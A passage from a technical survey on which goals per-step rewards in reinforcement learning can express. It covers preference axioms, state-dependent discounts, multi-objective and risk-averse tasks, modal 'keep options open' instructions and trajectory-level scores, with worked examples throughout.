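To derive the formula from the axiom, let r(t) be the utility of the one-step history t, and take A to be the history h and B to be the empty history, whose utility is 0. The indifference in the axiom then becomes u(t then h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h). Conversely, the formula implies the equation about gaps, which restates the axiom. Bowling and colleagues have formalised the theorem in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

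Applying the formula repeatedly gives the utility of a history as r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃) and so on. This is a return in which each transition has its own discount. If γ(t) is the same number below 1 everywhere, the utility is the ordinary discounted return. If γ(t) is 1 everywhere, it is the undiscounted sum of rewards. A value of 0 at one transition removes all later rewards from the sum, like the end of an episode. Alice's preferences determine the discount, so the designer can't choose it separately.

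They also determine the reward, up to a positive scale factor. Adding 1 to every reward can change the preference here because it favours longer histories, though it leaves the preference unchanged when all trajectories are infinite and share one discount.

Bowling and colleagues turn the theorem into an algorithm that asks Alice about histories of one and two steps. It finds her break-even gambles, converts them into utilities and computes γ(t) as u(t then t)/u(t) − 1. The number of questions depends on the number of transitions and the precision required, not on the length of the histories. The formula fails when u(t) is 0, but one can then compute γ(t) as [u(t then h) − u(t)]/u(h), using any history h with non-zero utility.

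### Why XOR breaks the axiom

In the XOR task, let A be action 2 in the second state and B be action 1 there. After action 1 in the first state, Alice prefers A. By the equation about gaps,

0 < γ(X, 1) × [u(A) − u(B)],

so u(A) must be greater than u(B). After action 2 in the first state she prefers B, so

0 > γ(X, 2) × [u(A) − u(B)],

and u(A) must be less than u(B). Both cannot hold. A discount can shrink the gap between two continuations or remove it, but no non-negative discount can reverse it. Bowling and colleagues mention only the first of these comparisons, but the contradiction needs both.

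This explains the failure differently from the identity between the policies' values. It also shows that varying the discount between transitions would not help.

### Every step must succeed

Other tasks look just as dependent on the whole history but satisfy the axiom. Suppose each step either succeeds or fails, and Alice cares only about the probability that every step succeeds. Write s(t) = 1 for a success and s(t) = 0 for a failure. The product of these numbers along a history is 1 if every step succeeded and 0 otherwise. The product for the empty history is 1, so subtract 1 to give it utility 0:

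u(h) = (product of s over h) − 1.

Putting t in front multiplies the product by s(t). Since the product for h is u(h) + 1,

u(t then h) = s(t) × [u(h) + 1] − 1 = [s(t) − 1] + s(t)u(h).

This has the form the theorem requires, with r(t) = s(t) − 1 and γ(t) = s(t). A success gives a reward of 0 and leaves later rewards at full weight. A failure gives a reward of −1 and multiplies later rewards by 0, so further failures don't lower the return. The expected return is the probability that every step succeeds, minus 1.

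This works only if the discount varies. With a fixed discount, the utilities of "success, success" and "failure, failure" would have the same sum as the utilities of the two mixed histories. In this example, the first sum is 0 − 1 = −1 and the second is −1 − 1 = −2.

The difference affects which policies rank higher. A designer limited to a fixed discount might give a reward of −1 for every failure. Suppose one robot always fails exactly one step in a ten-step run, while another has a 60% chance of a perfect run and otherwise fails all ten steps. With no discounting, the first robot has the better expected return, −1 against −4, even though only the second ever completes a perfect run.

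A designer can include the varying discount in an ordinary reward signal by multiplying the rewards by it beforehand. Bowling and colleagues do this for the case where Alice sends the rewards and Bob, the agent, receives them. In the all-success task, Bob would receive −1 at the first failure and 0 at every other step. But the reward for a failed step then depends on whether an earlier step failed, so the signal is no longer a per-step reward in the strict sense. If the designer can end the episode at the first failure, that has the same effect without this problem.

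The same algebra covers "at least one step must succeed", with r(t) = s(t) and γ(t) = 1 − s(t). "Exactly one step must succeed" cannot be represented, for the same reason as XOR, because a first success reverses what Alice wants from the next step.

### Earlier theorems with different conditions

Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, reached a similar formula by another route. Pitis's preferences concern prospects, which are pairs of a starting state and a policy to follow from there. Besides four axioms of the von Neumann–Morgenstern type, Pitis uses three about planning:

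- The agent is indifferent between two policies that produce identical behaviour from the starting state.
- It ranks plans for the next step in the same way before and after taking the current action.
- Following a policy for longer and longer before switching to another brings the utility ever closer to that of following the first policy forever.

Pitis also assumes that preferences over prospects do not depend on the time or earlier events. The utility of a prospect is then a reward for the first action plus a multiplier times the expected utility of what follows. The multiplier is positive and may differ between state-action pairs.

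Pitis motivates the varying multiplier with an agent that walks along a cliff forever on one of three paths. It can jump down to a lower path but can't climb back up. Staying on the high path has utility 50, the middle path 0 and the low path 100. Pitis also assigns utilities to several routes with jumps. A reward with a fixed discount of 0.9 that fits the best routes gives the high path a value of −30 and the middle path −20, which reverses their order. Pitis shows that this reversal occurs for every fixed discount below 1.

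Even so, for any fixed discount below 1, there is a reward under which the best policy's value exactly equals its true utility. Value and utility differ only for worse policies, as they can under the reward that singles out one desired policy.

Pitis allows multipliers above 1, as long as the future is discounted in the long run. The economists Richard Meyer and Larry Epstein had ruled out such multipliers in earlier work on similar formulas. Repeating a step with a multiplier above 1 often enough before a valuable outcome would make the utility grow without limit. Pitis replies that the agent need not assign values to impossible sequences. A chess player, for instance, never has to evaluate a game in which White plays the same pawn move forever. Bowling and colleagues keep the multiplier between 0 and 1.

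*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) replaces Pitis's extra conditions with a single axiom on lotteries over finite trajectories, called memorylessness. If lotteries L and M begin in the same state, and τ is any trajectory leading to that state, then Alice prefers L to M exactly when she prefers "τ then L" to "τ then M". As functions of the continuation h, u(h) and u(τ then h) therefore represent the same preference over lotteries, so they can differ only by a positive factor and a constant. For a single transition t, this gives u(t then h) = r(t) + m(t)u(h), with m(t) > 0.

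Memoryless preferences can still rank a history made of two better parts below one made of two worse parts. Suppose an agent takes a scenic or a dull route to work and then does a good or a mediocre job. The scenic route earns 2 but tires the agent, so that later rewards count for a tenth as much. The dull route earns 1 and leaves later rewards at full weight. A good job earns 10 and a mediocre one 9. On its own, the scenic route is better than the dull one, and a good job is better than a mediocre one, yet "scenic, good" totals 2 + 1 = 3 while "dull, mediocre" totals 1 + 9 = 10.

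To rule this out, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh add a stronger axiom, additivity, under which Alice can judge each part of a trajectory separately. Every multiplier must then be 1, so utility is the sum of the rewards. A still stronger axiom, path-obliviousness, covers tasks in which only the result matters, as in chess but not in gymnastics. Each state then has a score φ, and a trajectory's utility is the final state's score minus the first state's.

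The table shows what each condition implies when added to the four classical axioms. The last column assumes that the state doesn't record past failures.

| Added condition | Utility of t followed by h | "Every step must succeed" |
|---|---|---|
| None | Any number | Possible |
| Memorylessness | r(t) + m(t)u(h), with m(t) above 0 | Impossible |
| Temporal γ-indifference | r(t) + γ(t)u(h), with γ(t) from 0 to 1 | Possible |
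| Temporal γ-indifference with one fixed γ | r(t) + γu(h) | Impossible |
| Additivity | r(t) + u(h) | Impossible |
| Path-obliviousness | φ(last state) − φ(first state) | Impossible |

The all-success task violates memorylessness because Alice stops caring about the future after a failure. Her preference between L and M then becomes indifference, which the axiom forbids. Memorylessness is equivalent to the fifth axiom of Bowling and colleagues only if γ(t) is required to be positive. They state the equivalence for any non-negative γ(t), but their proof assumes that γ(t) is positive.

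### Without continuity, rewards become vectors

Some preferences violate continuity. Suppose Alice regards one outcome, such as a fatal accident, as so bad that no gain can justify any increase in its probability. If she prefers a fast safe trip to a slow safe trip, continuity requires that some gamble between the fast trip and the accident be exactly as good as the slow trip. But she prefers the slow trip to any gamble that risks the accident, and prefers the fast trip when there is no risk, so no gamble is exactly as good as the slow trip.

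In 1954 Melvin Hausner showed that if a preference satisfies the other three classical axioms, its utility is a list of numbers compared in dictionary order, so a later number matters only when all earlier ones are equal. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) extended this result to sequences of events. If the preference also satisfies a version of memorylessness, the utility of an event followed by a sequence is again a reward plus a multiplier times the utility of the sequence, but the reward is now a vector and the multiplier a matrix. The matrix lets higher-priority numbers influence lower-priority ones, but not the reverse.

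They also changed memorylessness so that an event must either preserve all of Alice's preferences about what follows or make her indifferent to everything that follows. The second kind of event has a multiplier of zero, so the new version allows the all-success task that the 2022 version excluded.

If only one outcome is intolerable, two numbers per outcome are enough. Safe outcomes get (0, their ordinary utility), and the intolerable one gets (−1, 0). Averaged over a lottery, the first number is the probability of safety minus 1. A plan that is 99.9% safe and earns nothing beats one that is 99.8% safe and earns a million, because the first number takes priority. When an ordinary event comes before a random future, its reward is multiplied by the probability that the future is safe, because a later accident sets the second number to 0 regardless of what came before.

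Shakerinava and colleagues prove that these problems still have an optimal policy that is deterministic, memoryless and best from every starting state, which suggests that the existence of such a policy does not depend on continuity. But their theorem does not directly cover the safety example, because it requires all the multipliers on the matrix's diagonal to be below 1, and the first multiplier in that example equals 1. If the number of steps is fixed, one can instead work backwards from the last step, although the best action may then depend on how many steps remain.

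They acknowledge that few practical goals rule out every trade-off. A single number may also be enough in a known, fixed environment. If there are finitely many policies to compare, a large enough penalty for the accident ranks the safest ones first, but the size needed depends on the environment.

### How much of the history matters

When a preference breaks the fifth axiom, the agent has to remember some of the past. To work out how much, Pitis suggests merging two histories if they end in the same state and lead to the same ranking of everything the agent might do next. In the XOR task, the two histories that reach the second state lead to opposite rankings, so they must stay separate. One bit of memory that records the first action is enough to tell them apart.

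*History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (Haskell, 2026) develops this idea into a full theory for problems with a fixed number of steps. Its axioms do not include independence, so utility need not be an expected sum of rewards. One function combines the possible future utilities into a single number, and another combines that number with the value of the present. Both functions may depend on the history, so the theory covers decision-makers whose past consumption changes their tastes or their attitude to risk.

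Haskell merges two histories if they end in the same physical state, the decision-maker is indifferent between them under every possible plan, and they remain equivalent after any next step common to both. Haskell proves that the merged histories form the smallest memory that supports this kind of step-by-step evaluation. If the available choices also depend only on this memory, working backwards over its states finds a policy that is optimal among all history-based policies, under some technical conditions.

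The theorems of Bowling and colleagues give a yes or no answer, whereas Haskell measures how far a preference is from needing no memory. Haskell's setting is narrower than reinforcement learning because the decision-maker chooses how much to consume while the physical state changes by itself. The theorem therefore does not cover a robot whose moves determine where it goes next. The smallest memory a preference needs may also be large, since some preferences depend on every detail of the past.

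### Demands of rationality or conditions of representation

Some of the axioms are easier to defend as rational requirements than others. Bowling and colleagues consider cyclical preferences incompatible with any coherent goal, which supports transitivity. Completeness is easier to doubt, and they cite the philosopher Ruth Chang, who discusses values that may not be comparable at all, such as justice and mercy, and the economist Robert Aumann, who developed a utility theory without completeness.

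Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh defend independence with the example of a coin that has already landed out of sight. If it shows heads, Alice gets the same thing whatever she chooses, and if it shows tails, she gets the option she chose, so she should choose the one she prefers. The argument assumes that she may judge each result separately, which someone who cares about the overall spread of risk would dispute. Giving safety absolute priority violates continuity and may be unwise, but it is hard to call incoherent.

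The fifth axiom is the least plausible as a requirement of rationality. Alice's XOR preference is complete and transitive, and a utility function represents it. Her preference also stays the same over time, since she wants the second action to differ from the first both before and after the first step. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh find it reasonable that if the current state contains everything needed to predict the future, it should also contain everything needed to compare futures. XOR is a counterexample, because the second state is enough to predict what each action will do but doesn't include the first action, which Alice cares about.

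Pitis is more cautious and defends only one of the four classical axioms, the one that rules out contradictory preferences. One of Pitis's reasons for ignoring the past is that many agents choose actions from their current input alone. That is a good practical reason for a designer to want preferences that ignore the past, but it doesn't show that other preferences are irrational.

Psychologists have found that people's choices violate the classical axioms in many ways. Bowling and colleagues answer that a goal is distinct from the behaviour used to pursue it, so people may have rational goals and pursue them badly. The theorem can then still apply to people's goals, but the distinction offers little help to anyone who must infer those goals from behaviour. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh warn that a reward inferred from an agent's choices may fit poorly unless the agent's preferences are known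 to satisfy the axioms.

Abel and Ho treat the axioms as choices, much as logicians can accept or reject the law that every statement is either true or false. On this view, the five axioms define one language for goals, and the theorem describes exactly what that language can express. This reading is more defensible, at least for the fifth axiom. If Alice thinks that axiom is unreasonable, the theorem still holds, but she will need another language to express her goals.

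### Policies or histories as the starting point

In 2021, Abel and colleagues started from preferences over policies, whereas Bowling and colleagues start from preferences over histories. A list of acceptable policies applies to only one environment, so Alice has to write a new one if the environment changes. A preference over histories can stay the same across environments, and the agent has to work out which behaviour serves it in each. Researchers who start from histories consider this a major advantage.

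The drawback is that Alice must compare lotteries that no policy in her environment could produce, and a violation among those lotteries may have no practical effect. Suppose she wants exactly one success in two steps, which violates the fifth axiom, but the first step always succeeds. A reward of 1 for failing at the second step then ranks every available policy correctly. The theorem shows that no reward represents her whole preference, but she would still need the linear program to find out whether some reward works in this environment.

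Pitis objects to both starting points. If a car speeds through a crossing and hits nobody, it is unclear whether to judge that trajectory by what happened or by what could have happened. One policy may be better than another in some parts of the environment and worse in others, so the comparison depends on where the agent is. Prospects avoid both problems because they include the starting state and leave chance events open. But Pitis concedes that there is no obvious way to ask people for preferences over prospects. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh add that the set of prospects is vast and continuous, whereas one can enumerate finite trajectories. Lotteries over trajectories also leave chance events open, which answers part of Pitis's objection.

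Preferences can also be defined over short clips of behaviour. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) gives axioms under which people compare clips by the reward in each clip plus the value they expect from the state in which it ends. Their choices then reflect their beliefs about the future as well as their goal. For example, someone might prefer a clip with little reward that ends near an exit to one with more reward that ends in a trap.

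Abel and Ho leave open whether to start from a goal's rewards (its form) or from the preferences behind them (its meaning). Starting from rewards makes computation easy, because standard methods turn rewards into values. Starting from preferences raises the questions of how long the preferences take to write down and how hard they are to compute with.

Whether average reward per step counts as more expressive than per-step reward depends on what one includes in the reward. Abel and Ho list it as more expressive, and they treat the rule for adding up rewards as part of the goal language. Bowling and colleagues let the preference determine the discount. Their theorem covers both discounted and average reward, because a policy with a higher average eventually has a larger total when nothing is discounted.

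## Trade-offs between goals, aversion to risk, and keeping options open

The axioms of Bowling and colleagues determine which preferences a per-step reward can represent. Skalse and Abate find these axioms hard to apply to practical goals and instead give direct tests for three common kinds of task: balancing several goals, avoiding risk, and keeping options open. They assume a fixed discount throughout.

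### Several goals at once

Suppose a truck brings water to two villages, A and B. Each day it can take a full load to A, take a full load to B, give each half a load, or stay at the depot. Nothing changes from day to day, so the environment has a single state. Let R₁ and R₂ be the number of loads that A and B receive on a given day. With γ = 1/2, a truck that goes out every day delivers a discounted total of 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 loads.

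| Policy | Expected total for A | Expected total for B | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Always B | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Always split | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Toss a coin each day between A and B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always stay | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Alice needs a rule for combining the two totals. Skalse and Abate consider any rule that ranks policies by their expected returns under the separate rewards. They prove in Theorem 1 that if some per-step reward produces the same ranking as the rule, then so does a weighted sum w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … with fixed weights. Per-step rewards therefore cannot express a rule that no such weighted sum can reproduce.

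In the water example, always splitting and tossing a coin give the villages the same expected totals, so Alice's rule must rank the two policies equally. A per-step reward R does this only if R(split) is the average of R(A) and R(B). We can set the reward for staying at the depot to 0, because adding a constant to every reward does not change the ranking here. R is then the weighted sum R(A) × R₁ + R(B) × R₂.

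The general proof uses the fact that a policy's value is the dot product of its visits and the rewards. If two policies have the same return under each separate reward, they must have the same value under R. An agent that takes every action with nonzero probability can shift its visits slightly in any direction the environment allows, so this condition holds across the whole space of visits. A linear function that stays constant whenever several others do must be a weighted sum of them, plus a constant.

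### What a weighted sum cannot do

Skalse and Abate apply the theorem to four rules:

- Worst-case maximisation ranks policies by the lower total, so always splitting beats both "always A" and "always B". Under a weighted sum, the value of splitting is the average of the other two, so it cannot be higher than both.
- Lexicographic priority compares A's totals first and looks at B's only to break a tie. Suppose Alice gives A a weight of 100 and B a weight of 1. "Always B" then has value 2, while a truck that visits A on one day in 200, and otherwise stays at the depot, has value 1. The rule prefers the second truck. A larger weight fails too, with a truck that visits A even less often.
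- A threshold rule counts how many villages get enough, say 0.8 loads. Splitting satisfies both villages and the two one-village policies satisfy one each, so the averaging argument applies again.
- A constraint might be to give B as much as possible provided A gets at least half a load. The best policy goes to A on a quarter of the days, chosen at random, and to B on the rest. As the truck shifts its trips from B to A, it moves up Alice's ranking until A has half a load and then moves down. A weighted sum can only rise, fall or stay level along the way.

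Each rule has special cases in which a weighted sum is enough. For example, if one village always gets less than the other, the worst-case rule needs only that village's reward. Any one of the rewards is also enough for this rule if they all rank policies in the same order, though Skalse and Abate list the first case as the only exception.

The worst-case rule also violates independence, one of the four classical axioms. Alice is indifferent between "always A" and "always B", but prefers a coin toss between them to either one. Scoring the whole trajectory instead of each step would not help, because under any scoring rule, the expected score of a coin toss between two policies is the average of their expected scores.

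If Alice cares only about the expected total of each reward, the agent does not need to remember how much it has already collected, although Skalse and Abate explain the difficulty intuitively by saying that the best choice may depend on those amounts. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post, proves that for any history-based policy with occupancy measure d, there is a memoryless policy with the same occupancy measure. In state s, the memoryless policy takes action a with probability d(s, a) divided by the total visits to s, so the agent may need to randomise.

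Memory does matter if Alice cares about the lower of the two villages' totals within each episode. According to Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025) in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, scoring the expected returns suits a policy that will run many times while its benefits accumulate, and taking the expected score suits a policy for which a single run matters. Suppose the truck can no longer split its load. A daily coin toss gives each village one load on average, but in most episodes one village gets more than the other. Going to A on the first day and to B every day after that gives each village exactly one load in every episode, but the truck has to remember whether the first day is over.

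### The likeness to Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a similar theorem about groups of people. Suppose that each person, and the group as a whole, maximises expected utility. Suppose also that the group is indifferent between two lotteries over outcomes whenever each member has the same expected utility under both. The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Replacing people with rewards and outcomes with trajectories gives a result very close to Theorem 1.

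Skalse and Abate point out two differences between their setting and Harsanyi's. Harsanyi assumed a finite number of outcomes, but there can be infinitely many trajectories. His condition covers all lotteries, while theirs covers only those that some policy can produce in the given environment. Harsanyi's theorem does not hold in general under these weaker assumptions, so they needed a separate proof.

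Harsanyi's theorem gives people who accept its conditions as requirements of rationality a reason to add up utilities. Theorem 1 only describes what a reward can express, so it gives Alice no reason to think she is wrong to put the worse-off village first.

### Goals with different discount rates

Theorem 1 assumes that all the goals share one discount. If they don't, even a plain sum of the goals can be impossible to express as a per-step reward. *Rational Multi-Objective Agents Must Admit Non-Markov Reward Representations* (Pitis, Bailey and Ba, 2022) adds two axioms to the classical ones. Pareto indifference requires an agent to be indifferent between two options that are equally good for every one of its goals. Dynamic consistency requires that it not change its mind about a plan merely because time has passed. The paper concludes that an agent with several goals needs rewards that depend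 on more than the current step.

Suppose the truck cannot split its load and Alice adds up the two villages' benefits. A load delivered on day t is worth 2 × (1/2)ᵗ to A or 0.9ᵗ to B. On days 0, 1 and 2, A's loads are worth 2, 1 and 0.5, while B's are worth 1, 0.9 and 0.81. The best plan is to go to A for two days and to B from then on, for a total of 3 + 8.1 = 11.1. "Always B" earns 10, "always A" earns 4, and a memoryless policy that mixes them earns something in between. Every per-step reward with a fixed discount has an optimal memoryless policy, so no such reward can make the best plan the only optimal one.

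If the truck's planner restarts the calculation each morning, A always looks better for the next two days. The truck keeps putting off the switch to B and ends with a total of 4. Pitis, Bailey and Ba connect this pattern to human procrastination. To stick to the original plan, the planner must multiply A's weight relative to B's by 5/9 each day, which makes the reward depend on how much time has passed.

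### If only the best policy has to be right

Theorem 1 requires a reward to rank every policy correctly. If Alice cares only about the best policy, and one deterministic memoryless policy would satisfy her, she can use a reward that only that policy maximizes. In the original water example, that reward is 1 for splitting and 0 for everything else, but it ranks the daily coin toss too low.

This method fails if every satisfactory policy needs randomness or memory. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an agent monitors two regions. From its base, the agent must go to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. In the long run, it must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible at the base. Choosing between the two available moves with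 equal probability solves the problem.

Suppose a step at the base earns 1, a step in the first region earns λ₁, and a step in the second earns λ₂. If both weights are below 1, the agent earns the most by returning to the base every other step, which is too often. If one weight is above 1 and larger than the other, the agent earns the most by staying in that region forever. The desired policy is optimal only when both weights equal 1, in which case every policy is optimal.

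Other per-step rewards fail as well. Each has an optimal policy that is deterministic and memoryless, and an agent with such a policy always leaves the base for the same region, so it can monitor at most one region in the long run. An agent with memory could monitor both by repeating a fixed patrol of one step at the base, two in the first region, one at the base and two in the second. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues provide the memory by raising a region's weight during operation when the agent has spent too little time there. In a simulation with four regions and required shares of 20%, 15%, 10% and 5%, the agent met all the requirements in each of 100 runs.

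Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021) show in *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* that a fixed per-step reward cannot, in general, express goals that are convex functions of how often the agent visits each state-action pair. Such goals include satisfying constraints and learning to imitate an expert.

### How much a single reward can lose

When no weighted sum is exactly right, the loss from using one can be large, as in a small example from the blog post on constrained problems. In state L, the agent can stay or move to state R, and in R it can only stay. The discount is 0, so only the first step counts. The main reward is 0 for staying in L and 1 for moving or for staying in R. A second reward is the same, except that moving earns −1. The agent's expected return under this second reward must be at least 0.

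Suppose the agent starts in L with probability 0.51 and otherwise in R. These are the values of three policies:

| In state L | Main return | Second return | Meets the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always move | 1 | −0.02 | No |
| Move with probability 0.96 | 0.98 | 0 | Yes |
| Always stay | 0.49 | 0.49 | Yes |

If Alice adds the second reward with a weight below 1, the agent always moves, and if the weight is above 1, it always stays. At exactly 1, the best policy only ties with all the others. A learner that returns the deterministic policy allowed by the constraint gets only half of the achievable main return. Always moving violates the constraint by only 0.02, so whether that shortfall is the right measure of the loss depends on how strict the constraint is.

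Under the worst-case rule, using weights to choose a policy can lose all the achievable value. If the truck cannot split its load, unequal weights make it best to visit the same village every day, and equal weights make that policy as good as any other. One village may then get nothing, although both could have had a full load. Any useful guarantee therefore needs further assumptions about the environment or how the learner breaks ties.

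Skalse and Abate left open how to bound the worst loss from replacing a multi-goal task with a single reward, but several later papers bound related quantities. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) studies language models trained on a reward fitted to people's preferences, and proves a lower bound on how much a group loses when developers fit one reward to everyone. The bound is higher for smaller groups with more distinctive preferences. In an experiment with film reviews, the majority wanted positive text and a minority wanted concise text. The trained model wrote text that was very positive but not concise.

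Chakraborty and colleagues compare the shared model with the best model for a single group. When groups disagree, any shared model may fall short of this standard, even one that maximises the welfare of the worst-off group. Their bound therefore does not isolate the shortfall caused by using a weighted sum.

Kim and colleagues study how many policies a decision-maker needs so that at least one is nearly optimal for each rule in a family ranging from maximising the average to maximising the minimum. If all rewards lie between two positive numbers L and U, and each rule needs a policy that achieves at least a fraction α of the best possible score, the number of policies needed grows at most in proportion to ln(U/L) / ln(1/α). In a simulated health programme, three policies were enough for α = 0.6. The result suggests that a few policies can cover many views of fairness, but it doesn't show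 how badly the average-maximising policy does under the other rules.

Designers may also be able to avoid the approximation. *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies concave rules, which favour balance between goals, and proves that a learner can get within ε of the best policy using on the order of 1/ε² samples, ignoring logarithmic factors. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs the same order of data, so learning with a nonlinear rule of this kind need not take much more data.

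### Aversion to risk

Alice might prefer a policy that always earns 5 over one that earns 11 or 0 with equal probability, even though the second has a higher expected return, 5.5. Economists usually model such a preference with a concave utility function, where each additional unit is worth less than the one before. If utility is the square root of the return, the sure 5 has a utility of 2.24 and the gamble has an expected utility of 1.66.

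If the agent makes just one choice, Alice can use the square root of each amount as the reward. This stops working when rewards add up over time. An agent that already has 100 compares √105 = 10.25 for the safe option with 10.27, the average of √111 and √100, for the gamble, so it should now take the gamble. The right action depends on what the agent earned earlier, and a per-step reward cannot reflect that.

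Skalse and Abate prove in Theorem 2 that when γ is at least 0.5, two per-step rewards that rank all infinite trajectories in the same order must have returns related by G₁ = bG₂ + a, where a and b are constants and b is positive.

This excludes concave utility because risk aversion changes how Alice ranks gambles but not how she ranks sure outcomes. If the return under a new reward were a concave increasing function of the old return, both rewards would rank individual trajectories the same way. By the theorem, the new return could then only be the old one rescaled by b and shifted by a. The sure option would be worth 5b + a and the gamble 5.5b + a, so the agent would still gamble. Skalse and Abate state the result for the standard exponential, power, logarithmic and quadratic utility functions.

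The proof represents each trajectory by its discounted visits to the state-action pairs. A trajectory that uses only two pairs adds γᵏ to the visits of one or the other at each step k. When γ is at least 0.5, the first pair's total can take any value between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), depending on which steps go to it. At γ = 0.5, choosing those steps is equivalent to writing the total in binary. The trajectories therefore include every possible division of visits between any two pairs. Both returns are linear functions of the visits, and they must be constant along the same sets of points. With so many points, this is possible only if one return is a rescaled and shifted version of the other.

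Skalse and Abate leave open whether the theorem needs the condition on γ, but a simple example shows that the theorem fails for some discounts. With γ = 0.1, suppose three state-action pairs earn 0, 1 and 2 under one reward and 0, 1 and 3 under another. Later steps count for so little that both rewards rank any two trajectories by the first step at which the trajectories differ. The rankings are therefore identical, even though the returns are not rescaled versions of each other. In practice the condition hardly matters, because designers usually choose a discount of 0.9 or more.

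The fixed discount matters more. Take the exponential utility u = 1 − e^(−αG), where G is an undiscounted total and α is positive. If a step with reward r comes before a history h, then

u(step then h) = (1 − e^(−αr)) + e^(−αr) u(h).

This is the form that Bowling and colleagues allow, with a reward of 1 − e^(−αr) and a step-dependent discount of e^(−αr). If r is never negative, the discount stays between 0 and 1, so a designer who can vary the discount can express this kind of risk aversion. With α = 0.1, the sure 5 is worth 0.39 and the gamble 0.33, whatever the agent has already earned. The square root cannot be written this way because it makes the agent's attitude to a gamble depend on earlier earnings.

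Theorem 2 also covers sequences of state-action pairs that could never occur in a particular environment. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that some environments, such as tree-shaped ones, allow other transformations, but the designer then has to know the environment in detail.

### Keeping options open

"You should always be able to return to the start" is a reasonable instruction for a robot. It requires the robot to avoid places it couldn't return from, even if it never has to go back. Skalse and Abate call such tasks modal, after the philosophical term for facts about what is possible or necessary. They define a modal reward as a function of the state, the action and the environment's transition probabilities. For example, it might give 1 for reaching a goal and −1 for entering a state with no way back.

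Their Theorem 3 has two parts. The first is that, for any known environment, some ordinary per-step reward ranks policies exactly as the modal reward does. This is easy to prove because the modal reward depends only on the state and action once the transitions are fixed. The second is that no single ordinary reward gives the right ranking in every environment unless the modal reward is "vacuous". This is true by definition, since "vacuous" means that such an ordinary reward exists. To apply the theorem, the reader therefore still has to do the main work of checking whether a given instruction is vacuous.

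An example with two rooms shows that the instruction about returning to the start is not vacuous. From the start, the robot can enter the left or the right room, and once inside it can wait or try the door. In one environment the left door locks behind the robot, and in the other the right door does. The modal reward is −1 for entering a room that locks and 0 otherwise.

| Policy | Modal value if the left door locks | Modal value if the right door locks |
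|---|---|---|
| Enter the left room and wait forever | −1 | 0 |
| Enter the right room and wait forever | 0 | −1 |

A robot that waits never tries the door, so each policy produces the same trajectory in both environments. Any ordinary reward therefore gives each policy the same return in both environments and cannot reverse the ranking. A score for the whole trajectory cannot reverse it either, because the trajectories are the same.

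If Alice knows which door locks, she can penalise entering that room. Skalse and Abate consider this unsatisfactory, because in a large environment she would have to list every state from which the robot can return. They argue that the point of reinforcement learning is to specify tasks for unknown environments. Their objection is weaker if the designer has a good simulator and can compute the list automatically, but the reward may still be wrong outside the simulator.

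The same concern is a reason to want modal instructions. A robot trained in simulation never to enter an unsafe state may learn to pass right next to one, which is dangerous if the simulation was slightly inaccurate. The instruction "never enter a state from which you could quickly reach an unsafe one" leaves a margin for error.

Skalse and Abate sketch a way to learn such tasks, though they have not tested it. While learning its main task, the agent learns how well it could do at a side task, such as reaching an unsafe state. The side task gives a reward of 1 for entering an unsafe state and has a low discount factor, such as 0.7. The first entry adds 1 to the side task's value if the agent could make it on the next step, but only 0.7⁴ = 0.24 if it would take five steps. Subtracting this value from the main reward keeps the agent away from states from which it could quickly reach an unsafe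 one.

One suggestion for the instruction about returning to the start is to multiply the main reward by a number that is 0 in states from which the agent cannot return. This works if the main rewards are positive. If the main reward is instead -1 at every step, the agent would receive 0 in those states and so have a reason to go there.

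## What a score for the whole trajectory can express

If an agent sees only one number per episode, whether it can be given many tasks that per-step rewards cannot express depends on where that number comes from.

### Two readings of the number

On the hidden-reward reading, the score is the sum of per-step rewards that the learner doesn't see. Efroni and colleagues study a model of this case in which each state-action pair has a random reward with a fixed mean, and the learner sees the episode's states, actions and total reward. A policy's value is still the dot product of its expected visits to each state-action pair and the mean rewards, so the score can express exactly the same tasks as per-step rewards.

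The learner has less information, though, because a two-step total of 1 could be 1 + 0 or 0 + 1. In the XOR loop, where the agent acts first in state X and then in state Y, adding 1 to both rewards in X and subtracting 1 from both in Y leaves every undiscounted two-step total unchanged. The learner can't tell the original rewards from the changed ones, but it doesn't need to, because both rank all policies in the same order.

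On the free-score reading, the number is a trajectory score F(τ), where τ is the trajectory and F may be any function. The value of a policy π is its expected score:

V(π) = Σ P(τ) F(τ), summed over all trajectories,

where P(τ) is the probability that the policy produces τ. Chatterji and colleagues use a version with yes-or-no labels. There F(τ) is the probability that τ gets the label "success", so a policy's value is its success rate.

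This is again a dot product, but with one entry per trajectory instead of one per state-action pair. A grid with nine squares and four moves has 36 state-action pairs, while an episode of ten moves allows 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 sequences of moves.

A learner can miss the task altogether if it wrongly treats a trajectory's score as the sum of hidden per-step rewards. Suppose a judge gives 1 to the XOR trajectories in which the two actions differ and 0 to the others. If the learner fits per-step rewards by least squares to equal numbers of all four trajectories, the best fit predicts a score of 1/2 for each, as if its actions made no difference. Alice can detect the mismatch from the scores. If they were sums of hidden rewards, the two trajectories with different actions would have the same total score as the two with matching actions, but the totals are 2 and 0.

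### What a free score adds

The judge's rule, "1 if the two actions differ, else 0", solves the XOR task. Policies 12 and 21 get a value of 1, and policies 11 and 22 get 0.

The gain is easiest to see with an agent that takes action 1 with probability p in X and, independently, with probability q in Y. Under a per-step reward, its value has the form a + bp + cq, where a, b and c are constants. Under the XOR score, its value is

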